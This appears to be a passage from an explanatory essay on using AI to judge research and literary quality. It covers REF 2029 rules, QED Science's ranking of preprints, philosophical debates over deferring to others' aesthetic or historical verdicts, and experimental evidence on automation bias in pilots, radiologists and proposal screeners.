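But if the AI scores every historian's work half a star too low, the history department's average will also be half a star too low. Before using such scores to distribute money, a government would need to compare them with careful human ratings in each field to check for this kind of bias. Even scores that are reliable enough for assessing a department would be too unreliable to decide one person's promotion.

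### Rules for 2029

REF 2029 (2025) assigns the assessment to expert panels covering 34 subject areas, which will consider research published from 2021 to 2028. This keeps people formally in charge but does not settle whether panel members may ask a chatbot about a paper. Many participants in Watermeyer's study expected panel members to use AI whatever the rules said.

Earney points out that UK Research and Innovation, the national funding agency, had issued guidance on AI in grant applications and their assessment, but that the REF had nothing as clear. Most universities had no formal policy either. The University of Liverpool's *Assessment, REF and KEF preparation* gives October 2026 as the date for the REF's final guidance.

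Liverpool's policy allows AI to help with editing and with modelling possible submissions, but bans it from REF decisions, so only people may judge the quality of research and choose what to submit. This separation may be difficult to maintain, because modelling can involve comparing the likely results of submitting different papers, and staff who have seen that comparison may find it hard to ignore.

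LSE's *Use of AI in REF preparations* puts more emphasis on disclosure, saying that REF documents should, where appropriate, state when and how much staff used AI and how people checked the results. Disclosure gives readers more information than an unenforceable ban. But checking that an AI's references exist is much easier than checking whether its opinion of a paper is fair, and a record of human checks does not show how closely anyone read the paper.

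### Ranking the top one per cent

QED Science, the company behind the QED scoring tool, has gone further by publishing AI verdicts on named papers. In July 2026 it released "The 1%", its list of the past year's best biology preprints, which are papers that researchers post online before peer review. Spichak (2026) explains in *Can AI Judge Study Quality?* that QED's AI agents break a paper into separate claims and score its originality and validity. The company says that the combined score estimates quality more accurately and with less bias than the rank of the journal that eventually publishes the paper.

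To support this, QED's team picked 100 papers whose scores conflicted with where they were published and asked experts which was right. The experts reached a confident answer on 70 and sided with QED on about 45 of those, or just over 64%. The result is encouraging, but with such a small sample the true figure could be anywhere from roughly 53% to 75%. Journal rank is also a weak standard to beat, since journals choose papers partly for topic and likely audience.

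Sina Booeshaghi, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that QED has not shown that its score measures quality. He found the score's correlation with the rank of the journals that eventually published the papers "inconsistent and noisy". Oded Rechavi, QED's co-founder, calls the correlation decent. If journal rank is a poor measure of quality, as QED says, even a decent correlation is weak evidence that the score is a good one.

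Booeshaghi also found that African and South American research was significantly underrepresented, and another critic noted that famous American institutions dominated the top of the list. Rechavi replies that those institutions have more money and more experienced researchers, so they probably do produce more of the best work. That may be true, but a score that favoured the style of well-funded laboratories would give the same result. Researchers cannot examine how the score works, because QED keeps its code private, but they could test it by changing the authors' names and institutions to see whether the scores moved, and by having experts rate papers with those details hidden.

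Booeshaghi ran the company's own report on its method through the QED tool, which gave it 46 out of 100. The score is weak evidence because the tool is meant to assess scientific manuscripts, not company reports.

The claim in the list's name is the hardest to defend. The two NeurIPS committees agreed on only three of the papers they chose as highlights, even though those papers all came from one field. Experts in different branches of biology would probably agree even less on how to rank the best preprints, so there may be no stable human ranking to compare the list with.

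The same kind of tool can be useful without ranking anything. Christian Rudolph, who studies DNA replication at Brunel University, gave an unpublished manuscript to a rival product, then called Paper Wizard. It pointed out a gap and suggested more experiments. He ran them and says they improved the paper. He has also had suggestions that made no sense, but as an expert he could recognise and ignore them.

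## Whether anyone should defer on taste or on history

AI judges still disagree with expert readers too often to have earned much deference about literature. But suppose one improved until its verdicts matched those of the best critics. Some philosophers would still object to deferring to it, meaning adopting its verdict without having grounds of one's own. Their argument is older than AI:

1. To judge whether a work is beautiful, moving or well made, a person has to experience it.
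2. Hearing someone else's verdict does not supply that experience.
3. So a person who adopts the verdict has not judged the work.

This argument shows that deferring is a mistake only if it also assumes that the person ought to have judged. A bookseller who stocks *Middlemarch* without reading it hasn't judged the novel, but has done nothing wrong.

Nor is the argument specific to machines. If it works, it also rules out deferring to a great human critic.

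### Kant and Wollheim on first-hand experience

The first premise goes back to Immanuel Kant's *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790). In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Testimony* (2024), Kant imagines a man who sees no beauty in a poem that everyone else admires. Kant writes that even "a hundred voices all highly praising it" cannot make him truly agree, because other people's pleasure proves nothing about beauty. The same argument would apply to praise from a hundred AI judges.

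Kant also rejected "principles of taste", rules that would let someone deduce from an object's description that it is beautiful. A rubric is close to a set of such rules. On Kant's view, a story could meet all 14 criteria on a list and still give a reader no pleasure, and the reader would not be mistaken. Spratt and Elgammal (2014), in *Computational Beauty*, returned to Kant when computer vision began to compete with art experts. They thought the technology challenged the experts' authority, which people had seldom questioned. Kant's argument challenges that authority too, since it gives nobody a reason to adopt an expert's verdict either.

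The British philosopher Richard Wollheim gave the first premise its modern name, the acquaintance principle. In his version, judgements of aesthetic value "must be based on first-hand experience of their objects" and can pass from one person to another only "within very narrow limits".

Philosophers disagree about what counts as first-hand experience. Someone who has seen only a good photograph of a painting can surely judge some of its qualities. *On an apparent truism in aesthetics* (Livingston, 2003) considers whether a description or another substitute might be enough. Conceptual art also poses a problem for the acquaintance principle, because the idea may matter more than the object. *In Defence of the Acquaintance Principle in Aesthetics* replies that a carefully qualified version of the principle survives these examples.

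Any accurate copy of a novel, including photographs of its pages, contains the whole work, but a summary does not. An editor who reads an AI's two-page summary of a 400-page manuscript might learn that the plot is original, but not whether the jokes are funny.

The premise also applies to the AI. A language model processes every word of a manuscript, but that doesn't show that it experiences the story. If it doesn't, it has not judged the story either, however accurate its score. The score would still be evidence about the novel. Similarly, a laboratory test might identify the wines that tasters will enjoy without tasting anything, and a merchant could sensibly use it.

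A bigger difficulty is that "judgement" has two meanings in this debate. Some philosophers use it for appreciation, which means finding a work valuable while experiencing it. The argument is then obviously sound, because nobody can appreciate *Beloved* just by hearing that it is good. But it does not rule out believing, on critics' word, that the novel is good. Other philosophers use "judgement" for that belief, and then the first premise needs defending, since many people who have not read the novel seem to have good reason to think it is good.

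### Knowledge that one should not use

Hopkins (2011), in *How to be a Pessimist about Aesthetic Testimony*, offers a defence that applies to belief. In his terminology, pessimists deny that people may form beliefs about beauty on someone else's word, while optimists accept that they may. The dispute concerns verdicts given without reasons, such as a bare score of 71. It does not concern a note that the narrator gives away the ending on page ninety, because the editor can check that page.

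Hopkins distinguishes two forms of pessimism. In the first, other people's verdicts cannot provide knowledge about beauty. One possible reason is that there is no such knowledge, but then it is hard to see why anyone should bother to judge for themselves. Another is that critics disagree too much for anyone to tell which are reliable, but that disagreement also gives people reason to doubt their own verdicts.

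A good track record causes this form of pessimism more trouble. Suppose an editor reads 400 manuscripts without looking at a tool's recommendations and thinks 40 of them good. The tool turns out to have recommended 36 of those 40 and 18 of the other 360. Of its 54 recommendations, 36 were good, so if it recommends another manuscript from the same sort of pile, the chance that the editor will like it is

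36 / 54 ≈ 67%

compared with 10% for a manuscript picked at random. With a good enough record, it would be strange to deny that the recommendation could give the editor knowledge.

Hopkins therefore prefers the second form of pessimism, in which a verdict can provide knowledge but some further rule forbids people to use it. One candidate for this rule is the acquaintance principle, read as a rule about which beliefs people have a right to hold. Another, which he calls the Requirement, is that people must grasp what makes the work good, such as the shape and colour of a pot. An AI's sound argument that a story works because of its structure might satisfy the Requirement, but not the acquaintance principle, which requires people to read the story.

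Hopkins points out that experts regularly refuse knowledge they could take from others. Philosophers, chemists and historians are supposed to work through the central questions of their fields themselves, even when they think a colleague is more likely to be right.

Hopkins argues that the rule does not apply when someone can neither judge for themselves nor remain undecided. A person choosing a film, for example, cannot watch everything that is showing, and picking at random risks a wasted evening, so they may rely on a friend's recommendation. Once they have watched the film, the rule applies again. If they still can't decide whether it was any good, they must not use the friend's opinion to settle the question.

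Hopkins doesn't claim to have shown that either rule exists, and he says its source would still need explaining. This is the weakest part of the case, because without an explanation an optimist can treat the supposed rule as a habit or a form of snobbery.

### The optimists' replies

The philosopher Aaron Meskin, an optimist, concedes that testimony may never provide "aesthetic experiences and artistic appreciation". This is consistent with optimism, which claims only that testimony can justify a belief. Fileva (2023), in *My Delicate Taste*, argues that none of the arguments for pessimism defeats a plausible version of optimism, though optimists still have to explain why pessimism appeals to so many people.

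In *Autonomy and Aesthetic Engagement*, Nguyen describes an explanation from another philosopher, Jon Robson, who thinks the rule covers what people say and not what they believe. Someone who says "It's a wonderful film" implies that they have seen it, while "My friend says it's wonderful" misleads no one. This explanation fits publishing well. An editor may privately believe that an unread manuscript is probably good because a tool scored it 90, but calling it "a dazzling debut" on the jacket would be dishonest.

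In *Aesthetic Testimony and the Test of Time*, Robson also finds a tension between two influential claims about judging art, one of which is that the surest test of a work is whether it lasts. Anyone who believes that Homer is great because readers have admired him for over two thousand years is relying on those readers' verdicts, so it would be hard to accept that belief and forbid all deference.

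Disagreement is another problem for pessimists. If someone finds an album dull but a perceptive friend admires it, most people would think the first listener has a reason to listen again. Simion and Kelp argue in *Aesthetic Disagreement, Aesthetic Testimony, and Defeat* that if such opposing evidence can undermine beliefs about art, that is some reason to doubt pessimism. If a verdict can properly weaken one belief, it should be able to support another.

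The optimists have the better of the argument about belief, at least until someone explains where the pessimists' rule comes from. 

### Could an AI be one of Hume's true judges?

David Hume's essay "Of the Standard of Taste" (1757) treats the joint verdict of critics he calls true judges as the standard of taste. These critics need good sense, delicacy, practice, experience comparing works, and freedom from prejudice.

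Good sense includes understanding a work's purpose and how its parts fit together. Language models can often explain how a subplot serves a novel, but the tests of fiction showed that they can explain a work fluently and still judge it poorly.

Delicacy is the ability to notice every ingredient. Hume borrows a story from *Don Quixote* in which two men taste a barrel of wine. One detects leather and the other iron, and people laugh at both until the emptied barrel turns out to contain a key on a leather thong. AI judges often miss such details. For example, Haverals and Martin's models mostly preferred the lipogram that contained the forbidden letter *e* when they were told that a person had written it.

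An AI has an obvious advantage in practice and comparison, since no critic could read as much as a language model has processed in training. But wide reading does not guarantee fine distinctions. In one test, Llama 3.3 gave every AI-written story 5 out of 5 for creativity. Hume also wanted critics to return to the same work, because a first reading is often confused. Running a model three times isn't quite the same, since each run normally starts with no record of the last.

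Freedom from prejudice means ignoring, among other things, whether the author is a friend or an enemy. Authorship labels sway current models more than they sway people. This failing is the easiest to reduce, because an editor can remove the names.

An AI that overcame all these problems would still differ from Hume's judges if it felt nothing. Hume bases taste on sentiment, and the five qualities matter because they help a critic feel the right response to a work. A machine without feelings could at most predict what true judges would enjoy. That might be enough for someone who wants a reliable recommendation, but the prediction should not count as part of the judges' joint verdict, because nobody could then use that verdict as a standard to check the prediction.

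### Nguyen's marathon runner

Hopkins left the rule unexplained, and Nguyen offers a reason for it. In Nguyen's view, people who look at art try to judge it correctly, but they do so for the sake of the trying. Games work the same way. Rock climbers aim for the top, yet many climb to clear their heads and would gain nothing from riding a lift there. On this view, someone who adopts an expert's verdict on a painting skips the effort that was the reason for judging it.

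In one of Nguyen's examples, a museum visitor called Brandon always follows the audio tour. He accepts its verdict on each painting only after seeing the relevant details for himself, but he never looks for anything else. Brandon satisfies the acquaintance principle because he has first-hand experience of the paintings, yet he misses much of what makes looking at art worthwhile. Nguyen therefore adds that people should reach their conclusions through their own efforts. A reader who asked a chatbot what to notice in every chapter would be in Brandon's position.

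Nguyen contrasts two ways friends could settle an argument about the film *Paprika*. One friend could point out that 83% of critics on Rotten Tomatoes liked it, which would end the conversation. Or they could read some good critics and watch the film again with those critics' observations in mind. An AI's score for a book is like the percentage, while its comments could help as the reviews do if the reader went back to the book.

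In *Art as a Shelter from Science*, Nguyen calls aesthetic practices "a constructed shelter from science", a small area of life where people can look closely at things for themselves. On this view, even a perfectly accurate AI judge would be a poor substitute for looking closely at a work oneself.

Nguyen's account applies less well to an editor with 1,000 submissions, who is choosing books for other people. Those readers care whether the books are good, not how much the editor enjoyed finding them. Nguyen allows for this by limiting the account to appreciation and accepting that other activities involving art have other purposes. The account therefore gives the editor no reason to avoid an accurate screening tool.

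Hopkins's exception supports the same conclusion. The editor has no time to read every manuscript, and choosing at random would be worse than using a good tool. But the exception doesn't cover a publisher that lays off its manuscript readers and then says nobody has time to read, because the publisher caused the shortage. It also ends once the pile is small enough to read.

At that stage the editor needs more than a correct verdict, because a score of 90 doesn't help with suggesting cuts, arguing with the author or explaining to colleagues why the book deserves their money. Nguyen also observes that people most admire works they never exhaust, and gives the Chinese poet Tu Fu as an example. A tool trained on quick votes for short stories may not detect that quality, so an editor who wants it has to read for it.

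### Collingwood's ban on authorities

Nguyen expects history to differ from taste, because historians want correct answers more than the pleasure of looking for them and so should sometimes defer. For history, science and the courts, Nguyen asks only for "indirect autonomy", which means that people may accept a claim from a source they trust if they understand why they trust that source.

Collingwood is much stricter in *The Idea of History*. He argues that a historian must reject a ready-made answer from anyone, even a learned colleague or an eyewitness, and that one who accepts it as historical truth "forfeits the name of historian". This applies even if the informant is honest and right, because historical knowledge has to rest on evidence the historian can produce, and a person who has only been told the answer has none to show.

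A historian of the Irish famine might ask an AI why the government closed the soup kitchens in 1847. The reply cannot be the historian's answer by Collingwood's standard, even if it is correct. But if the reply mentions a Treasury letter, the historian can find the letter and reason from it.

Collingwood compares the historian to a lawyer questioning witnesses. If a commander's dispatch claims a victory, for example, the historian asks why the army did not follow it up. Historians can also fill gaps in the sources. If the sources place Caesar in Rome on one day and in Gaul on a later one, historians can infer that he made the journey, but not whom he met on the way. The same distinction applies to the AI model Aeneas's restorations of Latin inscriptions, since historians can infer the rest of a standard formula but usually not a soldier's name.

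The obvious reply is that historians constantly rely on one another's catalogues, translations and datings, and nobody could check them all. Coady (1975), in *Collingwood and Historical Testimony*, points out that any investigation begins with data that people already accept as secure. A historian who had to establish every date from scratch would never get to explain the famine.

Collingwood concedes that people rightly believe one another in daily life, and that earlier historians are authorities for a novice, though less so as the novice improves. Hopkins's account of experts suggests a sensible compromise, in which a historian can take minor facts from others but should settle the field's central questions personally. The famine historian can trust a colleague's catalogue for the date of a letter, but should not adopt the colleague's view of whether ministers were to blame.

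This compromise also has a practical justification, which Nguyen takes from the philosopher Finnur Dellsén. Outsiders rely on expert consensus, which is valuable only if the experts reasoned independently. Agreement among ten historians is good evidence if each reached the conclusion from the archives, but it amounts to a single opinion if they all adopted it from the same language model.

### An AI as an authority

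People outside a field have to trust somebody, and the question is whether they could trust an AI. Hopkins describes two accounts of how people can gain knowledge by believing others. On the first, the listener needs evidence that the speaker is usually right about such things. On the second, the listener may believe the speaker unless something seems wrong, but gains knowledge only if the speaker has it.

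People dispute whether a language model knows anything, so the second account is an uncertain basis for trusting one. The first account requires only a good record, so it seems safer to treat an AI as a tested instrument than as a credible witness.

A track record supports trust only in the kind of judgement that people have checked. Aeneas's success at assigning inscriptions to provinces gives a non-specialist good reason to take seriously its suggestions about where an inscription came from, but no reason to trust it about why a province rebelled. A track record can also go out of date when a company replaces its model, so users have to test the new one.

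Such a record is easier to build in history than in taste. Researchers can check the province an AI predicts for an inscription against its known origin, but they can compare an AI's verdict on a novel only with other verdicts. An AI could therefore become an authority on the origins of inscriptions well before it became one on fiction.

Asking an AI to explain itself is not a good substitute for a record, and looking up the sources it cites is a better check. Coady notes that historians cannot question most of their witnesses, who are dead. A chatbot will answer as many questions as anyone likes, but Haverals and Martin found that the reasons it gives can change with the label on the text.

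### What a reader, a jury and a historian may do

A private reader can let an AI recommend a novel, just as they might ask a friend. If they finish it and are unsure what to think, the AI's score should not settle it, though its comments might be a reason to reread a chapter. A reader who defers to the score anyway loses only some of the pleasure of making up their own mind. With history, the same reader can reasonably accept a well-tested AI's answer about when the soup kitchens closed. Historians disagree about whether ministers were to blame, so on that question the reader should ask for the competing arguments instead of a verdict.

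A prize jury has less freedom to defer, because it announces a judgement of its own. Even an optimist who thinks jurors may accept an AI's judgement should object if they present it as theirs. Lack of time can excuse relying on AI only in the first round. At twenty minutes a story, the Commonwealth prize's 7,806 entries would take about 2,600 hours to read, while its last 25 would take just over eight. A jury might therefore use a well-tested tool to help with the first round, provided the rules say so, but it has to read the shortlist and choose the winner itself. Using the AI's score to break a tie would give the deciding vote to something that is not on the jury, so jurors who cannot choose between two finalists can argue for longer or split the prize instead.

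A historian can ask an AI for parallels, translations, forgotten articles and objections to a draft, and can take a minor date from it after checking the source. But the historian has to answer the main question of a book from the evidence. For example, an AI might suggest that the Treasury closed the soup kitchens to save money, and it might be right, but the historian needs to read the relevant letters before making that claim.

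## Automation bias

Automation bias can lead a juror or editor who means to make the final decision to adopt a machine's verdict even when their own evidence contradicts it. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested professional pilots for this bias. They attribute it to using a machine's signals as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", meaning that people use the machine as a shortcut and stop looking for themselves.

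Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an omission error, someone misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. For example, an editor might approve a misleading account of the Irish famine because a fact-checking tool reported no mistakes. In a commission error, someone follows a wrong recommendation from the machine, either without checking it or despite evidence against it. An editor might enjoy the opening of a novel but reject it because a tool scored it 41 out of 100.

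### Other reasons for agreeing with a machine

An editor can agree with a score of 41 for several reasons:

| Reason | What happens |
|---|---|
| Automation bias | The editor has good evidence that the novel works but rejects it because of the score |
| Anchoring | The editor gives the novel 55 instead of 70 because 41 was the first number they saw, whoever it came from |
| Complacency | The tool has been right for months, so the editor only skims the novel |
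| Reasonable trust | The tool has a better record than the editor on this kind of book, so the editor gives its score some weight |
| Cover | The editor had already decided to reject the novel and uses the score as an excuse |

These reasons overlap in practice. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* treats complacency and automation bias as related effects in which attention is central. Anchoring is easier to separate. An experimenter could tell half the editors that the 41 came from a colleague. If those editors moved towards it as much as the others did, the shift would not be due to the number coming from a machine.

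A single decision cannot show whether someone trusted a machine too much, because even a reliable tool is sometimes wrong. Researchers therefore need to test people with both good and bad advice. *Think Before You Accept* (2026), for example, gave students eight AI suggestions about their own proposals, four sound and four flawed. A student who accepts all eight relies on the AI too much, while one who accepts only the sound ones uses it well.

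People who use a machine as cover are not mistaken about it, so warning them about automation bias would do little good. They may also prefer to know little about how it works. Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, studied lending decisions in which participants could see an AI's predictions of who would default. When explanations revealed that the AI penalised non-White or female borrowers, participants were more likely to overrule it. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations.

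### The flight simulator

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) reported the best-known early experiment in *Does automation bias decision-making?* Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, gives details of what appears to be the same experiment. Eighty students used a joystick to follow a moving target on a screen. They also had to press buttons when their aircraft passed points on a map or when a gauge entered its red zone.

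Half the students had a computer aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned them that the aid could be wrong but that the map and gauges were always right. Over 100 events, the aid missed six and gave wrong instructions on another six. These are the average numbers of errors per student, worked out from the scores in the report:

| Events | Without the aid | With the aid |
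|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid got right | 16.2 | 5.0 |
| 6 that the aid missed | 0.2 | 2.4 |
| 6 with wrong instructions from the aid | Not applicable | 3.9 |
| All 100 | 16.3 | 11.3 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3%. Those with the aid also followed about two-thirds of its wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the same screen.

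The aid still helped overall, preventing about 11 errors on the events it got right and causing about six on the others. The abstract of the 1999 article reports that students without an aid did better. In the NASA report, this is true of the events the aid got wrong but not of all 100 events.

The figures also allow a rough estimate of how bad an aid would have to be to do more harm than good. This one saved 0.127 errors for each event it got right and added 0.515 for each event it got wrong, so the two effects would cancel out when the share of wrong events was

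0.127 / (0.127 + 0.515) ≈ 20%

This assumes that people would react to a worse aid in the same way. They would probably trust it less.

Many students followed the aid even though they underestimated its accuracy. They thought it gave correct instructions about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. Overrating the aid therefore does not explain their errors. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map made more commission errors, with a correlation of 0.66. This correlation is strong, but it comes from only 39 students and does not show that the feeling caused the errors.

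Skitka then tested whether people ignore other evidence or fail to look at it. Seventy students imagined flying a plane with engine trouble. The computer recommended shutting down one engine, while the gauges pointed to the other. When the students knew how reliable each source was, they mostly chose the more reliable one and showed no overall preference for the computer. This suggests that people in the simulator made commission errors because they did not check the gauges. An editor may be similarly unlikely to check an AI's score, since doing so could mean reading a 300-page manuscript.

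In a further experiment with 144 students, adding a second crew member made no difference, and neither did telling students that they must verify the aid's instructions or displaying the word "Verify" beside each one. Training that explained the two kinds of error cut commission errors by about a third, from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but had no effect on omission errors. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, though this result suggests that training can reduce one kind of error.

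### Radiologists with wrong AI ratings

Trained experts can also show automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was an AI system. The suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

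| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced group got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the suggestion was wrong. But the study compared right suggestions with wrong ones rather than with no suggestions, so the gaps in accuracy combine the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* also points out that the suggestions were simulated, so the study measured how radiologists respond to supposed AI advice, not how they use a real tool. Radiologists might soon stop trusting a tool that was wrong 30% of the time.

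*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a smaller study, did include readings without AI. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels, on 20 brain scans. When the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell from 63.3% without AI to 23.3%. The share fell from 60.0% to 46.7% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63.3% for very experienced ones. Each percentage comes from only 30 ratings, but both studies suggest that experience offers some protection.

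### Screening innovation proposals

*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment on a task closer to judging quality. The researchers worked with MIT Solve, which gives prizes and support to start-ups with social aims. They took 48 of the 531 entries to its 2024 competition on health equity and had 228 people decide which should go through to the next round. An earlier version, *The Narrative AI Advantage* (2025), describes the method in detail.

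The screeners included 72 experts (MIT Solve staff, reviewers and affiliates) and 156 students and recent graduates. Each saw proposals under two of three conditions: no AI verdict, a verdict alone from OpenAI's GPT-4, and a GPT-4 verdict with written reasons. A timer counted down two and a half minutes for each proposal.

Entries had to pass five criteria. MIT Solve's staff regarded three of them as factual, such as whether the start-up had a prototype. They regarded the other two as matters of opinion: whether the application was complete, appropriate and intelligible, and whether it was good enough to deserve an outside reviewer's time. The table shows how often screeners reached the same decision as the AI:

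| AI's verdict | AI verdict hidden | Verdict shown | Verdict and reasons shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Reject on a factual criterion | 59% | 82% | 79% |
| Reject on a matter of opinion | 24% | 44% | 56% |

The AI's reasons made a clear difference only when it rejected proposals on matters of opinion. About three-quarters of screeners would have passed these proposals without seeing the AI's verdict, but more than half rejected them when they saw the verdict with reasons. These rejections influenced experts at least as much as the students and graduates, so the protection that experience gave the radiologists may not extend to judgements of quality.

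Agreeing with the AI more often is a mistake only if the AI was wrong, so the researchers compared the screeners' choices with ratings by outside judges. The versions of their paper describe the results differently. In *The Narrative AI Advantage*, screeners who saw verdicts without reasons chose better proposals than either of the other groups. In the later 2025 abstract, both AI groups made better choices than people working alone. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes a newer version in which bare verdicts improved decisions, while verdicts with reasons did not and led screeners to reject more proposals that an expert panel would have passed. The size of the harm is therefore uncertain, but in every version the written reasons made people follow the AI more often without making their choices better than bare verdicts did.

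The time limit may have strengthened the effect. A 200-word explanation takes most of a minute to read, which leaves less time for the proposal. The effect might be weaker for an editor who has a whole afternoon for a manuscript, but an editor with 1,000 manuscripts works under similar time pressure.

### When explanations help

Other experiments also give little reason to rely on explanations as a safeguard. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that written explanations made people somewhat more likely to follow an AI's predictions but did not substantially change how often those people were right.

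*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a more favourable result for explanations. They raised the odds of a correct decision by about 16%, with no measurable drop in how often people corrected the AI. The estimate is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from no effect to a 33% increase. According to the paper, the result does not show that explanations help people tell good advice from bad.

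People may read an AI's explanations instead of checking its recommendations. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), participants used an AI tool to plan nurses' shifts while researchers tracked their eye movements. They liked the explanations, but looked at them instead of the shift plan they were supposed to judge. They did not accept significantly more of the AI's recommendations, so the study is evidence that they checked less, but not that they made worse decisions.

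Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* reports that people are more likely to engage with an AI's explanation if checking it is easier than doing the task themselves. In one earlier experiment, participants could either answer a reading question themselves or check an AI's summary and explanation. Both took about the same effort, and people tended to accept the AI's answer without checking it.

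By this account, an editor might benefit from a note that a romance has no love interest until 60% of the way through, because a quick search can confirm it. A note that the narrator's voice never comes alive is less useful, because the editor has to read the book to check it.

### Why taste may be more vulnerable

None of these experiments tested literary or artistic taste, so the claim that automation bias is worse there than in medicine is an inference. It may be worse because mistakes of taste seldom come to light. A biopsy or a later scan can show that a radiologist misread a mammogram, but no test shows that an editor was wrong to reject a novel. Poor sales at another publisher would not prove the editor right either. An editor therefore gets few chances to learn when a tool is unreliable.

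It is easy to write plausible reasons for almost any verdict on a story. A critic can call the same spare prose "disciplined" or "thin". In experiments with Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, models praised or criticised the same spelling depending on who they were told had written it. This makes an AI's literary verdict harder to check than its claim about a shadow on a scan, which a radiologist can compare with the image.

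Fluent writing may make these reasons more persuasive than they should be. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes this as plausible in medicine but reports finding no study that tested it directly. Lane and colleagues provide some support, since the persuasiveness of the AI's reasons and their consistency across criteria helped to explain why screeners agreed with the AI.

Among screeners who would otherwise have disagreed with a factual rejection, a verdict without reasons persuaded about 56%, compared with only 27% on matters of opinion. Adding reasons changed these shares to 48% and 42%. These figures do not show that people are more easily led on matters of opinion in general. People seem to hold on to their opinions fairly well against a verdict alone, but less well when it comes with reasons.

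A reader who has finished a novel can compare the AI's assessment with their own reaction. The risk of automation bias is probably greatest when an editor sees a score and a fluent explanation, reads five pages and stops.

### Errors left among 1,000 manuscripts

Suppose an AI gives the wrong verdict on 150 of 1,000 manuscripts. Suppose also that readers catch 60% of its mistakes if they form their own opinion before seeing its verdict, but only 20% if they see the verdict first. These rates are invented, but the 20% is close to a result from a mammography study, in which inexperienced radiologists were right on 19.8% of the mammograms with wrong AI suggestions.

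| | Readers judge first | Readers see the verdict first |
|---|---|---|
| AI's mistakes | 150 | 150 |
| Mistakes that readers catch | 90 | 30 |
| Mistakes left | 60 | 120 |

Readers who see the AI's verdict before judging for themselves leave twice as many of its mistakes uncorrected, 120 rather than 60. But they may also overturn fewer of its correct verdicts. If they wrongly overturn 2% of the 850 correct verdicts, they add 17 mistakes, for a total of 137. If readers who judge first overturn 10%, they add 85, for a total of 145.

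In that case the independent readers do slightly worse, and neither group improves much on the AI's own 150 mistakes. Judging first reduces the total number of mistakes only if it leads readers to wrongly reverse fewer than 60 additional verdicts, about 7% of the 850 the AI got right. A publisher would need to measure both kinds of mistake before deciding which order is better.

### People and AI together

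A meta-analysis of 106 studies by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Working together did bring some gains on tasks that involved creating content. Judging a manuscript is a decision, so publishers have reason to doubt that an editor using AI will do better than the editor or the AI would alone, though a particular editor and tool may differ from the average.

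People using an automated aid can do better than people alone and still do worse than the aid alone. In the flight simulator, students responded correctly to about 84 of 100 events by themselves and about 89 with the aid. That was barely better than the aid alone, which was right on 88. Historians who used Aeneas had a similar result when they restored and dated Latin inscriptions.

A person improves on an AI's judgements only if they overrule it mainly when it is wrong. This is difficult if both rely on the same evidence. MIT IDE, a digital economy research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, describes a finding that people do not account for the overlap between what they know and what an AI knows.

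An editor who counts the same flaw twice, once from reading a manuscript and again through an AI's low score, will be too confident about rejecting the book. The editor might start out thinking a novel is equally likely to be good or bad, and judge that a clumsy first chapter and a low AI score are each three times as likely for a bad novel as for a good one. If the two signals are independent, the odds that the novel is bad are 3 × 3 = 9 to 1, or 90%. If the AI gave the low score only because of the first chapter, the odds are still 3 to 1, or 75%.

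### Losing practice

Relying on AI may also weaken the skills needed to check it. Undark's *Are We Offloading Critical Thinking to Chatbots?* (2025) describes a Microsoft study in which workers who had more confidence in generative AI reported thinking less critically when they used it. This is weak evidence of lost skill, because the study relied on self-reports and people who dislike checking may be more inclined to trust AI.

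Cramer reports in *AI's impact on cognitive ability* that people in an MIT experiment who relied on AI to separate fake news from true stories became less able to do so without it. Editors who check histories need a related skill, but theirs may fade more slowly because they have years of practice that most chatbot users lack.

Junior readers at a publisher can learn to judge manuscripts by reading hundreds of bad ones. If a tool removes those manuscripts, they will have less experience when they start to choose books themselves. In the mammogram and aneurysm studies, inexperienced readers of the scans were the most easily misled. A publisher could therefore save time for a few years and end up with editors who are worse at noticing the tool's mistakes. None of the studies described here tested this in publishing.

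### Ignoring a good tool

People can also trust machines too little. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, describes algorithm aversion, in which people reject an algorithm's information when making a decision. This can do as much harm as automation bias. A student in the flight simulator who ignored the aid completely would probably have made about 16 errors, as the students without an aid did, instead of 11.

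The two tendencies can occur in the same group. In Skitka's engine scenario, students on average favoured neither the computer nor the gauges, but some consistently favoured one and some the other. One person can also show signs of both, as the simulator students did when they underrated the aid but still followed its wrong instructions. Warning such people that the machine makes mistakes might lower their opinion of it without making them check it.

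Disagreement with an AI does not prove that people are averse to it, either. In the MIT Solve experiment, 44% of screeners passed proposals that the AI had rejected on matters of opinion, even after reading its reasons. Some may have distrusted the AI, while others may have seen merit that it missed.

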